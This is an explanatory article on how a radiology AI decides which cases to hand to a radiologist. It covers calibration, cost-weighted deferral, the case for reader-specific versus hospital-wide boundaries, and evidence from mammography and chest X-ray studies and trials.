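# Setting an AI diagnostic tool's deferral rule for each radiologist

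## What it means for a diagnostic AI to hand a case to a radiologist

A diagnostic AI is software that assesses medical images, for instance to determine whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Some of this software is now approved to decide part of a caseload without a doctor and hand the rest to a human reader, usually a radiologist, the physician who specialises in interpreting images. Handing over a case is called deferral. The deferral rule (the "rejector" in machine-learning papers) is the function that chooses between the AI and the reader for each case. The deferral boundary is the level of AI confidence at which that choice changes.

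Suppose an AI finds no fluid on a film and is 88% confident in that answer. On Monday night the radiologist on call is a chest specialist, who gets 94 out of 100 films like this one right. On Tuesday a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital is covering a staff shortage. She reads mostly knees and shoulders, and gets 82 out of 100 such films right. The numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary, and *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) uses a stand-in like her as a motivating example. If the hospital wants to minimise errors and counts them all equally, the AI should hand the film to the specialist on Monday, because she makes 6 errors per hundred and the AI makes 12. On Tuesday the AI should keep the film, because the stand-in would make 18.

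The film and the AI's output were the same on both nights. A rule such as "hand over anything below 90% confidence" therefore gives the same result on both, which on Tuesday leads to six extra errors per hundred such films. An average-reader rule is one boundary fitted to the pooled accuracy of all of a hospital's radiologists. A reader-specific rule takes account of who would receive the case.

### Four ways to use the AI

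Most radiology AI advises the radiologist rather than deferring cases. The radiologist reads every case with the software's output alongside and signs the report. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for breast screening, separates two generations of these tools: computer-aided detection, which marks a region to look at without assessing how suspicious it is, and computer-aided diagnosis, which adds that assessment. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a detection aid that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Other tools help write the report. Northwestern Medicine's 11 hospitals used a generative system in live reporting for five months in 2024, covering nearly 24,000 reports, according to Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed,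 accuracy never seen before* (2025). A newer Aidoc product drafts chest X-ray reports, but the radiologist still gives final approval (Hall, 2026).

An AI can also act as a second reader. In European breast screening, two radiologists interpret each mammogram, and the AI can replace one of them. It then reads the image independently. Vara contrasts this with decision support, which is how most breast-screening AI works. The other radiologist still reads every mammogram.

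Some software decides no cases and only reorders the queue. AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* describes a tool that moves suspicious mammograms up the worklist so that someone reads them sooner. A practice can also use the tool to send suspicious cases to its most senior radiologists, which is a crude way of taking the reader's identity into account.

Deferral in the strict sense needs an AI that closes some cases by itself. Two European products do this, and both close only normal cases. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, it checks chest X-rays for 75 abnormalities, writes the report if it finds none, and otherwise forwards the image to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* states that the report is final and that no human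 doctor takes part in it. Vara's product received the equivalent certificate for screening mammograms in September 2026. The AI reports the examinations it classes as clearly normal and sends the rest to at least one radiologist. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the certificate covers organised population screening but not women with symptoms.

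The trade calls both the third and the fourth arrangement "triage", so a claim about one is easily mistaken for a claim about the other. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that the mode in which readers use an algorithm may affect how its performance should be analysed. Vara's German study, which followed more than 460,000 women between 2021 and 2023, found a higher cancer detection rate with AI than without, but according to MedTech Dive it compared ordinary double reading with double reading supported by AI. Constantin likewise complains that the headline study tested a different mode from the one on the certificate. The result is encouraging for AI as an adviser, but it is only indirect evidence about an AI that closes cases alone.

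Real deferral is still rare at the end of 2026, as far as anyone can tell. Vara itself writes that screening programmes will not adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow", and MedTech Dive reports that the rollout will follow each country's guidelines and readiness. In February 2026, radiologists were still debating whether AI should read chest X-rays alone at all. An article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) gives one reason for caution. In a comparison of four generative models, the share of acceptable output ranged from 28% to 67%, and the rate of hallucination (findings the model made up) ranged from 5% to 55%. Those models write reports, and are a different kind of software from a tool that only has to recognise a normal film, so a hospital considering an autonomous system would have to know which kind it was buying.

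### What "right 94 times out of 100" leaves out

The opening example gave each reader one number. Real evaluations need several, because a reader can be wrong in two directions.

Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have fluid around the lungs. The prevalence, the share who have the condition, is 10%. A reader who flags 90 of those 100 has a sensitivity of 90%. If the same reader clears 720 of the 900 people without fluid, the specificity is 80%, and the other 180 are false alarms. The reader is right on 810 of the 1,000 X-rays, or 81%.

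If the same reader sees a thousand people at a prevalence of 1%, only 10 have fluid. The reader finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 198 of the 990 healthy people. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, and overall accuracy is almost the same (80.1%), but only about one in 23 flagged people now has fluid, down from one in three. Overall accuracy can be badly misleading when disease is rare. Around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, by Vara's figure, so a reader who called every one normal would be right about 97% of the time and would miss every cancer.

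All of these figures depend on the reference standard, the answer against which an evaluation scores both AI and reader, such as a biopsy, a later scan or the verdict of an expert panel. This standard can be unreliable. CheXpert, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, takes its training labels automatically from the written reports. Its better labels cover only small sets, 200 patients whose labels three radiologists agreed on and a further 500 labelled by eight. If a panel is wrong on 5 films in 100, a reader who is right on all 100 scores 95%, and a reader who shares the panel's mistakes scores higher. Such errors matter for deferral because the rule has to compare two error rates that may differ by only a few percentage points.

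The result also depends on how many radiologists read the film. Under single reading, only one does, so no second reading can offset that person's weaknesses. Under double reading, if each radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and a flag from either is enough, the two together would miss only 4 if their misses were unrelated. Their misses are never quite unrelated, because a faint lesion is faint for both, so the true number is between 4 and 20. Double reading can also increase false alarms. If each radiologist wrongly flags 5 of 100 healthy women, together they could flag nearly 10.

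Most diagnostic models return a score between 0 and 1, which developers often present as a probability. A score of 0.08 for fluid would then mean 92% confidence in "no fluid". The AI's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Out of 200 films to which it gives 90% confidence, it should be right on about 180. If the AI is right on only 160, a rule that compares the stated 90% with a radiologist who is right 85% of the time will leave those films with the AI, even though its actual accuracy is 80% and the radiologist should have read them.

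A deferral rule needs confidence scores that are calibrated and that also vary from film to film. If 10% of patients have fluid, a program that answers "no fluid, 90% confident" on every film is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help the rule choose which films to hand to the radiologist.

The simplest deferral rule applies two cut-offs to this score. The AI reports "normal" for scores below the lower cut-off and "abnormal" for scores above the upper one, and it passes the cases in between to the radiologist. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) used this scheme in one version of its system. ChestLink and Vara's product in effect use only the lower cut-off, and a radiologist sees every case above it.

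### What changes when the tool reaches a new hospital

A developer sets up the tool and its deferral rule using data from certain places. When a hospital elsewhere buys the tool, several conditions differ at once from those in the developer's data.

Images differ between hospitals because scanners and imaging protocols do, and patients differ in age, ethnicity and other medical conditions. Brady and colleagues list both differences among the sources of bias. They want hospitals to check an AI's accuracy on the local population before clinical use and to watch for drift afterwards. Drift can also come from changes outside the hospital. European screening programmes are extending their age ranges, for example, and Vara says this can shift a tool's performance even if the software stays the same.

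A change in disease frequency can spoil an AI's calibration even when the images look the same as before. For example, an AI might correctly give a film a 1% chance of disease at a clinic where 2% of patients have the condition. At a clinic where 10% have it, the odds of disease are about 5.4 times as high (1 to 9, against 2 to 98). If sick and healthy patients produce the same kinds of film at both clinics, the odds for this film rise by the same factor, and its true chance of disease is about 5%. An AI that still gives 1% and closes the case as normal will miss roughly five times as many sick patients among such films as its developer promised.

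The developer may have data on thousands of patients but no decisions by any radiologist who works at this hospital. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Madras and colleagues thought a developer could do without data from the specific decision-maker, since people tend to make similar errors and a model that had learned from some of them might work for others. Tailor and colleagues argue that a system built around one doctor fails when another takes over, because it hands over cases the machine would have handled better and keeps cases the doctor would have handled better. Even a radiologist the system has learned from can change, for example through illness. But they also argue that what a system learns from some radiologists should partly apply to the next, because radiologists have similar training and certification. Both positions can be partly right, and how far each holds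 depends on how much radiologists differ.

The hospital usually can't fix any of this by retraining the AI, because it buys a locked version, the one the regulator assessed. But the hospital or the vendor can adjust the rule around the AI, which converts raw scores into believable probabilities and sets the boundary at which cases pass from the AI to the radiologist. Vendors already do some of this for each site. Oxipit runs a clinic's own X-rays through ChestLink before deployment, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. Vara's monitoring system sets and tracks an operating point for each site, and can return a site to full radiologist reading when its signals go outside their limits, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports. To adjust the rule for each radiologist, someone also has to collect a context set, which is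 a small number of cases with known answers, together with that radiologist's decisions on them.

### Where the idea comes from

Machines that can decline to answer predate radiology AI by decades. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, dealt with machines that read printed characters, some of them smudged, and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the general relation between the two rates. The usual modern version assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. A fixed penalty ignores differences between the people who might take the rejected case. Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", which replaces it with the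 loss that the actual decision-maker would incur on that case. Their example is a skin-cancer model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then showed how to train the classifier and the rejector together from samples of a given expert's decisions. They proved that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the training objective leads to the best possible rule. They tried the method on CheXpert, with simulated experts in place of radiologists. Sontag said at the time, in MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in*, that the team had not yet tested the system with human experts, and that it would need some "minimal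 onboarding" before it could work with a new one.

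## How the best deferral rule depends on the reader

The rule behind the Monday and Tuesday example follows from a short calculation. Count a loss of 1 for every wrong final answer and 0 for every right one, whoever gave it. This is the 0-1 loss, and its average over all cases is the error rate of the AI and the reader together. Write *x* for a case as the AI sees it, *y* for the true answer and *e* for the reader on duty. If the AI decides the case, the expected loss is the chance that its answer is wrong, which is smallest when it gives the most probable answer. If the reader decides, the expected loss is the chance that reader *e* is wrong on a case like this one. Each case adds its own loss to the total, so the lowest total comes from choosing the smaller loss every time. The best rule is therefore to defer when

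P(reader *e* is correct | *x*) ≥ the highest class probability, max P(*y* | *x*).

Mozannar and Sontag proved this for a single reader, and Tailor and colleagues made the rule depend on the reader, *e*. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that when several radiologists are available, the best rule compares the AI with whichever of them is most likely to be right on that case.

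The left-hand side is the reader's accuracy on cases that look like *x* to the AI, which may differ greatly from that reader's overall accuracy. It also reflects information the reader has and the AI lacks, such as the patient's history. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that such contextual information improved performance on average. A reader can therefore be more accurate than even an AI that extracts all the information in the image.

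The right-hand side assumes an ideal AI, which hospitals don't have. For a classifier that can't be retrained, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a practical version of the rule, which defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set threshold. So with a locked product, the AI's calibrated confidence is the number to compare with the reader's performance.

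### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Minimising the 0-1 loss means maximising overall accuracy, so the rule above can miss every case when disease is rare. Suppose a calibrated AI gives each of 1,000 chest films a 4% chance of showing fluid, and 40 of the patients have fluid. The AI answers "no fluid" every time and is right on 960 films. A reader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would be right on only 804, so the rule leaves all 1,000 films with the AI, which misses all 40 patients. The reader would have missed 4 of them but raised 192 false alarms.

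Mozannar and Sontag saw a version of this in their chest X-ray experiments. One of their comparison methods, which deferred only when the AI's confidence was low, never deferred a film that the AI had called negative, because positive films were so scarce that the AI was very confident in its negatives, including the wrong ones. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, trace the problem to two assumptions built into accuracy: that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, and that disease is as common in use as in the test data.

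The remedy is to put the costs into the comparison. Let *p* be the AI's probability of disease, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and T the cost of the reader's time. Then

AI's expected cost = the smaller of *p* × M and (1 − *p*) × F

reader's expected cost = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × F + T

and the system should defer when the reader's cost is no higher than the AI's. The sensitivity and specificity are those of reader *e* on cases like this one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same ingredients, but also considers a human who never errs. For such a human the reader's cost shrinks to T, and it no longer matters who is on duty.

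Suppose a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and ignore reading time for now. On the 1,000 films, the AI's errors are then as bad as 800 false alarms and the reader's are as bad as 272, so all the films should go to the reader. A more cautious colleague, who rarely flags anything, has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. She would be right on 940 films, compared with the first reader's 804, but her errors are as bad as 288 false alarms, so the first reader is slightly better despite being less accurate. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) similarly points out that when choosing among several experts by plain accuracy, the "optimal" expert only has to be best on the common classes and can be worse than the others on the rare ones.

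Accounting for reading time narrows the range of films the tool should hand over. If the first reader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on every film, she should receive those with a disease probability between 1.1% and 28.6%, ignoring reading time. If reading a film counts as 0.3 of a false alarm, the range shrinks to between 2.7% and 17.9%.

T can take several forms. Mozannar and Sontag let it vary from case to case, which would suit a hospital where some examinations take much longer to read than others. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferral as a multiple of the expert's error plus a constant. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) applies a fixed cost to every consultation in an analysis of real readings by 159 radiologists. None of these formulas specifies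 how bad a miss is, so a hospital has to decide that for itself.

### What averaging the readers loses

The average-reader rule is the same formula with the reader averaged out. In the 0-1 version, the system defers when

the average over readers of P(reader *e* is correct | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*),

with each reader counted in proportion to the cases he or she receives. This is the best possible rule for a system that knows who is on the staff but not who is on duty. Once the system does know, the average discards useful information. Readers below the average get too many cases and readers above it get too few.

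Tailor and colleagues showed this in a small simulation. Each case is a point on a plane that belongs to one of two classes and one of three well-separated clusters. Two clusters contain a single class each, so a simple classifier gets them right. The third is an even mixture of both classes, so the AI can only guess there. The three simulated readers are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, wherever the point lies. The average-reader system used the same deferral boundary for all three. It deferred too much to the 1% reader, who does far worse than guessing on the mixed cluster, and too little to the 95% reader. A system that was first given 60 of the reader's past decisions deferred nothing to the 1% reader and the whole mixed cluster to the 95% reader.

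Averaging explains only the over-deferral. If the three readers are equally common, their average accuracy is 58.7%, which is above the AI's 50%, so an exact average-reader rule would always defer the entire mixed cluster to the reader. That is the right decision for the 95% reader. The system that Tailor and colleagues trained evidently deferred less than that, which is a failure of fitting. The 1% reader is also an odd case, because reversing her answers to a two-way question would make her the most accurate of the three. The simulation makes the mechanism easy to see, but it can't be used to estimate how much a real hospital would gain.

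Another invented example, with a more ordinary pair of readers, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Reader A is right on 95% of films and reader B on 80%, whichever films they get. They share the work equally, so their average accuracy is 87.5%. The AI is calibrated, and its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

The average-reader rule defers every film on which the AI is less than 87.5% confident. For A, the boundary should be at 95%. The AI keeps the films between 87.5% and 95%, although A would do better on them. These are 15% of all films, because the band covers 7.5 of the 50 points in the confidence range. A's advantage falls from 7.5 points at 87.5% confidence to zero at 95%, an average of 3.75 points, so the rule lowers accuracy across A's caseload by 15% of 3.75, or 0.56 percentage points. For B, the boundary should be at 80%. The films between 80% and 87.5%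 go to B although the AI would do better on them, and the same arithmetic gives the same loss of accuracy. Each reader's caseload therefore has one extra error in every 178 films.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the reader decides every film | 95.00% | 80.00% |
| Accuracy under the average-reader rule | 94.69% | 83.44% |
| Accuracy under the reader-specific rule | 95.25% | 84.00% |
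| Films deferred, average-reader rule | 75% | 75% |
| Films deferred, reader-specific rule | 90% | 60% |

Under the average-reader rule, A's films are diagnosed slightly less accurately than if A had read them all without AI. The reader-specific rule corrects this by sending more films to A and correspondingly fewer to B. The hospital's total reading stays the same, but A may not welcome the extra work.

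The loss grows with the square of the reader's distance from the average, because a more distant reader has both a wider band of misrouted films and a larger average loss on each. The loss is one error in 1,600 films for a reader 2.5 points from the average and one in 44 for a reader 15 points away. Most of the benefit of reader-specific rules would therefore come from a few unusual readers, and the number of those at a hospital has to be estimated from measured differences between radiologists.

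Films that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, so a reader's accuracy probably rises with the AI's confidence, which the example doesn't account for. The gap between the two accuracies then changes more slowly as confidence rises, so a given difference between readers shifts the boundary further. If B's accuracy rose by half a point for each point of AI confidence, and were still 7.5 points below the average reader's throughout, the misrouted band would be 15 points wide and the loss would double to 1.1 points.

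Reader-specific boundaries also require the AI's confidence to be calibrated at more levels. Flores and colleagues point out that a decision at a single threshold needs calibration only at that threshold. One boundary at 87.5% is safe if the AI's confidence is accurate around 87.5%. Separate boundaries for A and B require it to be accurate at both 80% and 95%, and a larger staff would require accuracy across the whole range in between.

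### Equal scores, different strengths

Two readers can have the same overall accuracy and still need different rules. Suppose half of a hospital's films raise the question of fluid and half the question of a fracture. Reader C is right on 97.5% of the fluid films and 77.5% of the fracture films, and reader D the other way round. Both are right 87.5% of the time overall, so a rule based only on overall accuracy would treat them identically and do no better than the average-reader rule. A rule based on their accuracy for each finding would move the boundary by 10 points, up for one finding and down for the other. With the same AI as before, that adds one percentage point of accuracy for each reader, nearly twice the gain for A and B.

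The gain is much larger if C and D are both on duty and the system can choose between them. Sending each deferred film to whichever reader is stronger on that question raises overall accuracy from 89.1% to 97.6%. Nearly all of the increase comes from matching films to readers, and a hospital could get most of it with a sensible rota and no AI.

Tailor and colleagues tested specialisation with simulated readers on photographs of everyday objects, traffic signs and skin lesions. For the objects and the lesions, each reader was perfect on one class, and on the others knew the answer with a set probability and otherwise guessed. Adapting to the reader helped most when that probability was 10%, and helped less as the probability rose towards 95% and the readers became nearly alike. This trend agrees with the arithmetic above. However, the size of the gain does not carry over to a hospital, because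 the most specialised readers, unlike any radiologist, were right on only about 27% of the object photographs, which were split equally among ten classes.

### How a system learns the rule

Developers train neural networks on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, because they can't train on the 0-1 loss directly. Training works by making small changes to the network that lower the loss, but a small change usually alters no decision and so leaves the 0-1 loss unchanged.

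The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag designed treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A network that chooses among K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, and a function called softmax turns these into positive shares that add up to 1. For a training case with true answer *y*, on which the reader answered *m*, the loss is

−log(share of the true answer) − [1 if *m* = *y*, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

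The term for the true answer is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. It applies to every case and falls as the share given to the right diagnosis rises. The term for "defer" applies only when the reader was right, and it falls as the share given to "defer" rises. When the reader was wrong, only the classifier's term applies, and raising the share of the right diagnosis lowers the share of "defer" because the shares add up to 1. When the reader was right, both terms apply, and the loss on that one case is lowest when the right diagnosis and "defer" each get half.

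Over many similar cases, each output's share in the compromise settles in proportion to how often the terms favour it. If *q* is the reader's chance of being right, the share of each diagnosis is its true probability divided by 1 + *q*, and the share of "defer" is *q* divided by 1 + *q*. Because the divisor is the same, "defer" has the largest share exactly when the reader is more likely to be right than the AI. For the film from the opening example, where the AI was 88% sure of "no fluid", the specialist's 94% chance of being right gives shares of 0.454 for "no fluid", 0.062 for "fluid" and 0.485 for "defer", so the AI defers. The stand-in's chance is 82%, so a network trained on her decisions would give 0.484, 0.066 and 0.451, and the AI would diagnose the film itself.

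An AI tool can make the right deferral decision even when its probabilities are wrong. Dividing the share given to "defer" by the share given to everything else should recover the reader's chance of being right (0.485 / 0.515 = 0.94). But a trained network can give "defer" more than half, which puts the result above 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happened on 39.4% of test images in a simulation with everyday photographs. Their alternative gives each output its own yes-or-no probability. It cut the average gap between the stated and the actual chance that the expert was right from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points, even with the original method's impossible values capped at 100%. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) later traced the fault to the symmetry of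 the loss and fixed it with an asymmetric softmax. A hospital that only wants the AI-or-reader decision might not notice the difference, but one that wants to add the cost of reading time afterwards needs believable probabilities.

### Why a rule learned from one reader fails with another

The network's "defer" output depends only on the image. The network learns where one reader tends to be right and applies that pattern to whoever is on duty. If a developer fits the system to reader A and the hospital uses it with reader B, the boundary stays at 95% when it should be at 80%. The system then wrongly defers 30% of all films to B. This lowers accuracy by an average of 7.5 percentage points on those films and 2.25 points overall, or one extra error in 44 films. That is four times the loss under the average-reader rule, because the loss grows with the square of the distance between readers and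 A is twice as far from B as the average reader is.

Joint training can also leave the AI weak on some cases. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups and a classifier too simple to handle both. If the reader is perfect on one group, the classifier should ignore that group and focus on the other. Their loss has an optional weight that encourages this by making the classifier's term count for less whenever the reader is right. In 200 simulated trials, setting the weight to zero beat training the classifier separately by 6.4 percentage points on average. But if a new reader is weak on the neglected group, neither the AI nor the reader can handle those cases, and adjusting the boundary won't help. Before buying a locked product, a hospital should ask whether the developer trained the classifier alongside particular readers or added the deferral rule afterwards.

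A radiologist's accuracy can also change during the day, so the best deferral rule for that reader may change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist whose accuracy on CheXpert films declined over each working day. A system that ignored the time of day reached an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen film with a finding gets a higher score than one without it) of 0.792, and one that followed the reader's changing accuracy reached 0.837. They took the pattern of decline from a study of tired trainees and deliberately exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain with a real radiologist is probably smaller.

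## Setting one deferral boundary for a whole hospital

Most archives don't have enough data to fit a separate rule to each radiologist, so developers have usually used one rule fitted to the average reader, sometimes across several sites. Researchers have tested versions of this rule on large archives of real readings. Related systems have run in clinics since 2021, though almost always with a radiologist reading every case.

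### Two cut-offs on one score

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used about 1.2 million mammography examinations from eight sites in the German screening programme. The researchers developed the AI on data from six sites and kept the other two for a final test. Vara funded the study.

Their rule is the two-cut-off scheme from the first section, in which the radiologist decides the cases between the cut-offs. They call the AI's decisions below the lower cut-off "normal triage" and those above the upper one a "safety net". The two cut-offs serve the same purpose as the two ends of the range of disease probabilities in the previous section, but Leibig and colleagues chose them by trying pairs on validation data, not by weighing how bad each kind of error is. For each pair, they calculated the joint sensitivity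 and specificity of AI and radiologist, and they looked for the largest gain in sensitivity that did not lower specificity. With the pair they chose, 97% of cancers score above the lower cut-off and 98% of normal examinations score below the upper one.

Under this rule, the AI is expected to close about 3 in 100 of these cancers as normal. The rule can still reduce the total number of missed cancers, because the average radiologist reading alone missed about 13 in 100, and the safety net catches some of those.

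| At the two unseen sites | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist, unaided | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI deciding every case | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI and radiologist with two cut-offs | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The combination beat the radiologist by 2.6 points in sensitivity and 1.0 point in specificity, and the AI correctly closed 63.0% of examinations as normal. On the full caseload the AI was worse than the average radiologist, so the gain came entirely from limiting it to cases where its score was extreme. With a different pair of cut-offs, the AI closed 73.8% of examinations, and specificity rose by 2.5 points with no clear change in sensitivity. Another pair raised sensitivity by 6.1 points but lowered specificity by 2.4 points, and the AI closed only 44.5% of examinations.

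These results come from a simulation on past cases. It assumes that the radiologist accepts every confident call, including missed cancers and false alarms, so the AI effectively decides those cases alone. The archive held only cancers that screening had found, so the extra sensitivity comes from cancers that one of the two original readers missed and the other caught. A programme with double reading already finds those. Leibig and colleagues also averaged the two readers' decisions on each examination, and the data did not identify the readers, so we can't tell from the study which radiologists would do better with the AI and which would do worse.

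A 2025 Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues used double reading as its comparison, which is a harder test. It gave the AI a separate measure of uncertainty instead of treating an extreme score as a sure one. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI closes a case or recalls the woman only when its prediction is confident, and two radiologists read the rest. Screening with this rule found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, similar to double reading by radiologists. This was again a simulation, on 41,469 examinations from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. One of the researchers said "We're not there yet" in the RSNA release when asked about sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram.

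### Fitting the boundary to past decisions

Searching for cut-offs works well with thousands of cancers, but a single hospital has far fewer. Google researchers designed CoDoC for this situation. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published the following year. CoDoC is added to a locked AI and does not process images. It needs three numbers for each past case: the AI's confidence score, the reference standard and the clinical opinion.

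The method asks what would change at each score if the radiologists decided instead of the AI. Suppose the AI answers "disease" above some operating point and "normal" below it. Below that point, deferring catches the sick patients whom the radiologists flag, but it also brings in their false alarms. Above it, deferring removes the false alarms that the radiologists would clear, but loses the sick patients they would miss. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much sensitivity counts, and specificity counts for 1 − λ. The advantage of deferring at a given score is then

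below the operating point: λ × (share of all sick patients who have this score and whom readers flag) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom readers flag)

above it: (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom readers clear) − λ × (share of all sick patients who have this score and whom readers clear).

CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive, so the deferral boundary lies where this function crosses zero.

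In an invented example, λ is 0.17, which is roughly right if 1% of patients have cancer and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. Suppose 4% of all cancers and 10% of all normal mammograms have scores near some low value, and the radiologists flag 75% of those cancers and 8% of those normals. Deferring these cases gains 0.17 × 4% × 75%, or 0.51%, and loses 0.83 × 10% × 8%, or 0.66%, so the AI should keep them. Suppose also that 6% of the cancers and 4% of the normals have scores near a somewhat higher value, and the radiologists flag 80% of those cancers and 12% of those normals. The gain is then 0.82% and the loss 0.40%, so these cases should go to a radiologist. The boundary is somewhere between the two scores.

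Those shares are hard to estimate from little data. With a few dozen cancers, most scores have no cancer near them, and the boundary can move a long way without changing any decision on the past cases, which leaves a search no basis for choosing among those positions. CoDoC replaces each case with a small hump spread over the neighbouring scores and adds the humps up, a standard technique called kernel density estimation. This produces smooth curves that cross zero at definite places. The developers choose the width of the humps using a separate set of cases. CoDoC and the cut-off search of Leibig and colleagues gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 tuning cases.

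For British breast screening, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the rule on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 cases to choose among candidate rules. They tested it on 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred to the normal British process of two readers plus arbitration, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which is about a fifth fewer false alarms (the abstract gives 25%). Sensitivity rose slightly, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

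A second setting raised sensitivity by 3.4 points and lowered specificity by 1 point. The paper also counts this as a success because specificity was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. That margin was 5 points, which is generous in screening. Per 1,000 women, this setting finds about half a cancer more and raises about ten more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. A hospital that considers one miss as bad as 20 false alarms would only just accept that trade.

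CoDoC can also show that deferral isn't useful. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using 23,954 people screened in Dhaka and three radiologists' readings. For three of the systems, deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the AI alone. For the two most accurate systems, it brought no significant improvement. To test whether a better rule could have helped, they allowed up to ten separate deferral regions and fitted the rule directly to the test cases, which biases the result in the rule's favour. Even this rule barely beat the AI alone. Deferral can help only if radiologists decide better than the AI in some range of scores, and for these two systems there was practically no such range.

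That limit applies to rules that use only the AI's confidence and treat the radiologists as a single group. If one of the three radiologists was much better than the other two, a rule tailored to each radiologist might still identify cases worth handing to that person. The experiment did not test this.

In the one reader-by-reader test of CoDoC, Dvijotham and colleagues used British readers whose decisions had not been used to fit it. Every reader improved, by an average of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. This is the best evidence for using one boundary for everyone, but it is limited because a reader counted as improved if either measure went up. The test also compared the shared boundary with no AI, so it doesn't show how much more a personal boundary would have added. In the previous section's invented example, reader B also gained from the average-reader rule but would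 have gained more from a personal one.

### What happened in clinics

Three large projects have since put AI into working breast-screening programmes. All three used the same cut-offs whoever was on duty.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a normal result. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for being no worse (HealthDay, 2026). Sensitivity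 was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This is strong evidence that an AI score can safely direct radiologists' effort, but weaker evidence for deferral, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software from the first section, directly follows up the simulation by Leibig and colleagues. It used the same two cut-offs in principle, but radiologists read every examination and made every decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) could therefore report how often radiologists accepted the software's confident calls, as the simulation had assumed they would. The safety net showed a warning on 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had just judged unsuspicious. Radiologists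 accepted 1,077 of those warnings, or 48%, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also sent 5% of the examinations tagged "normal" to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers among them.

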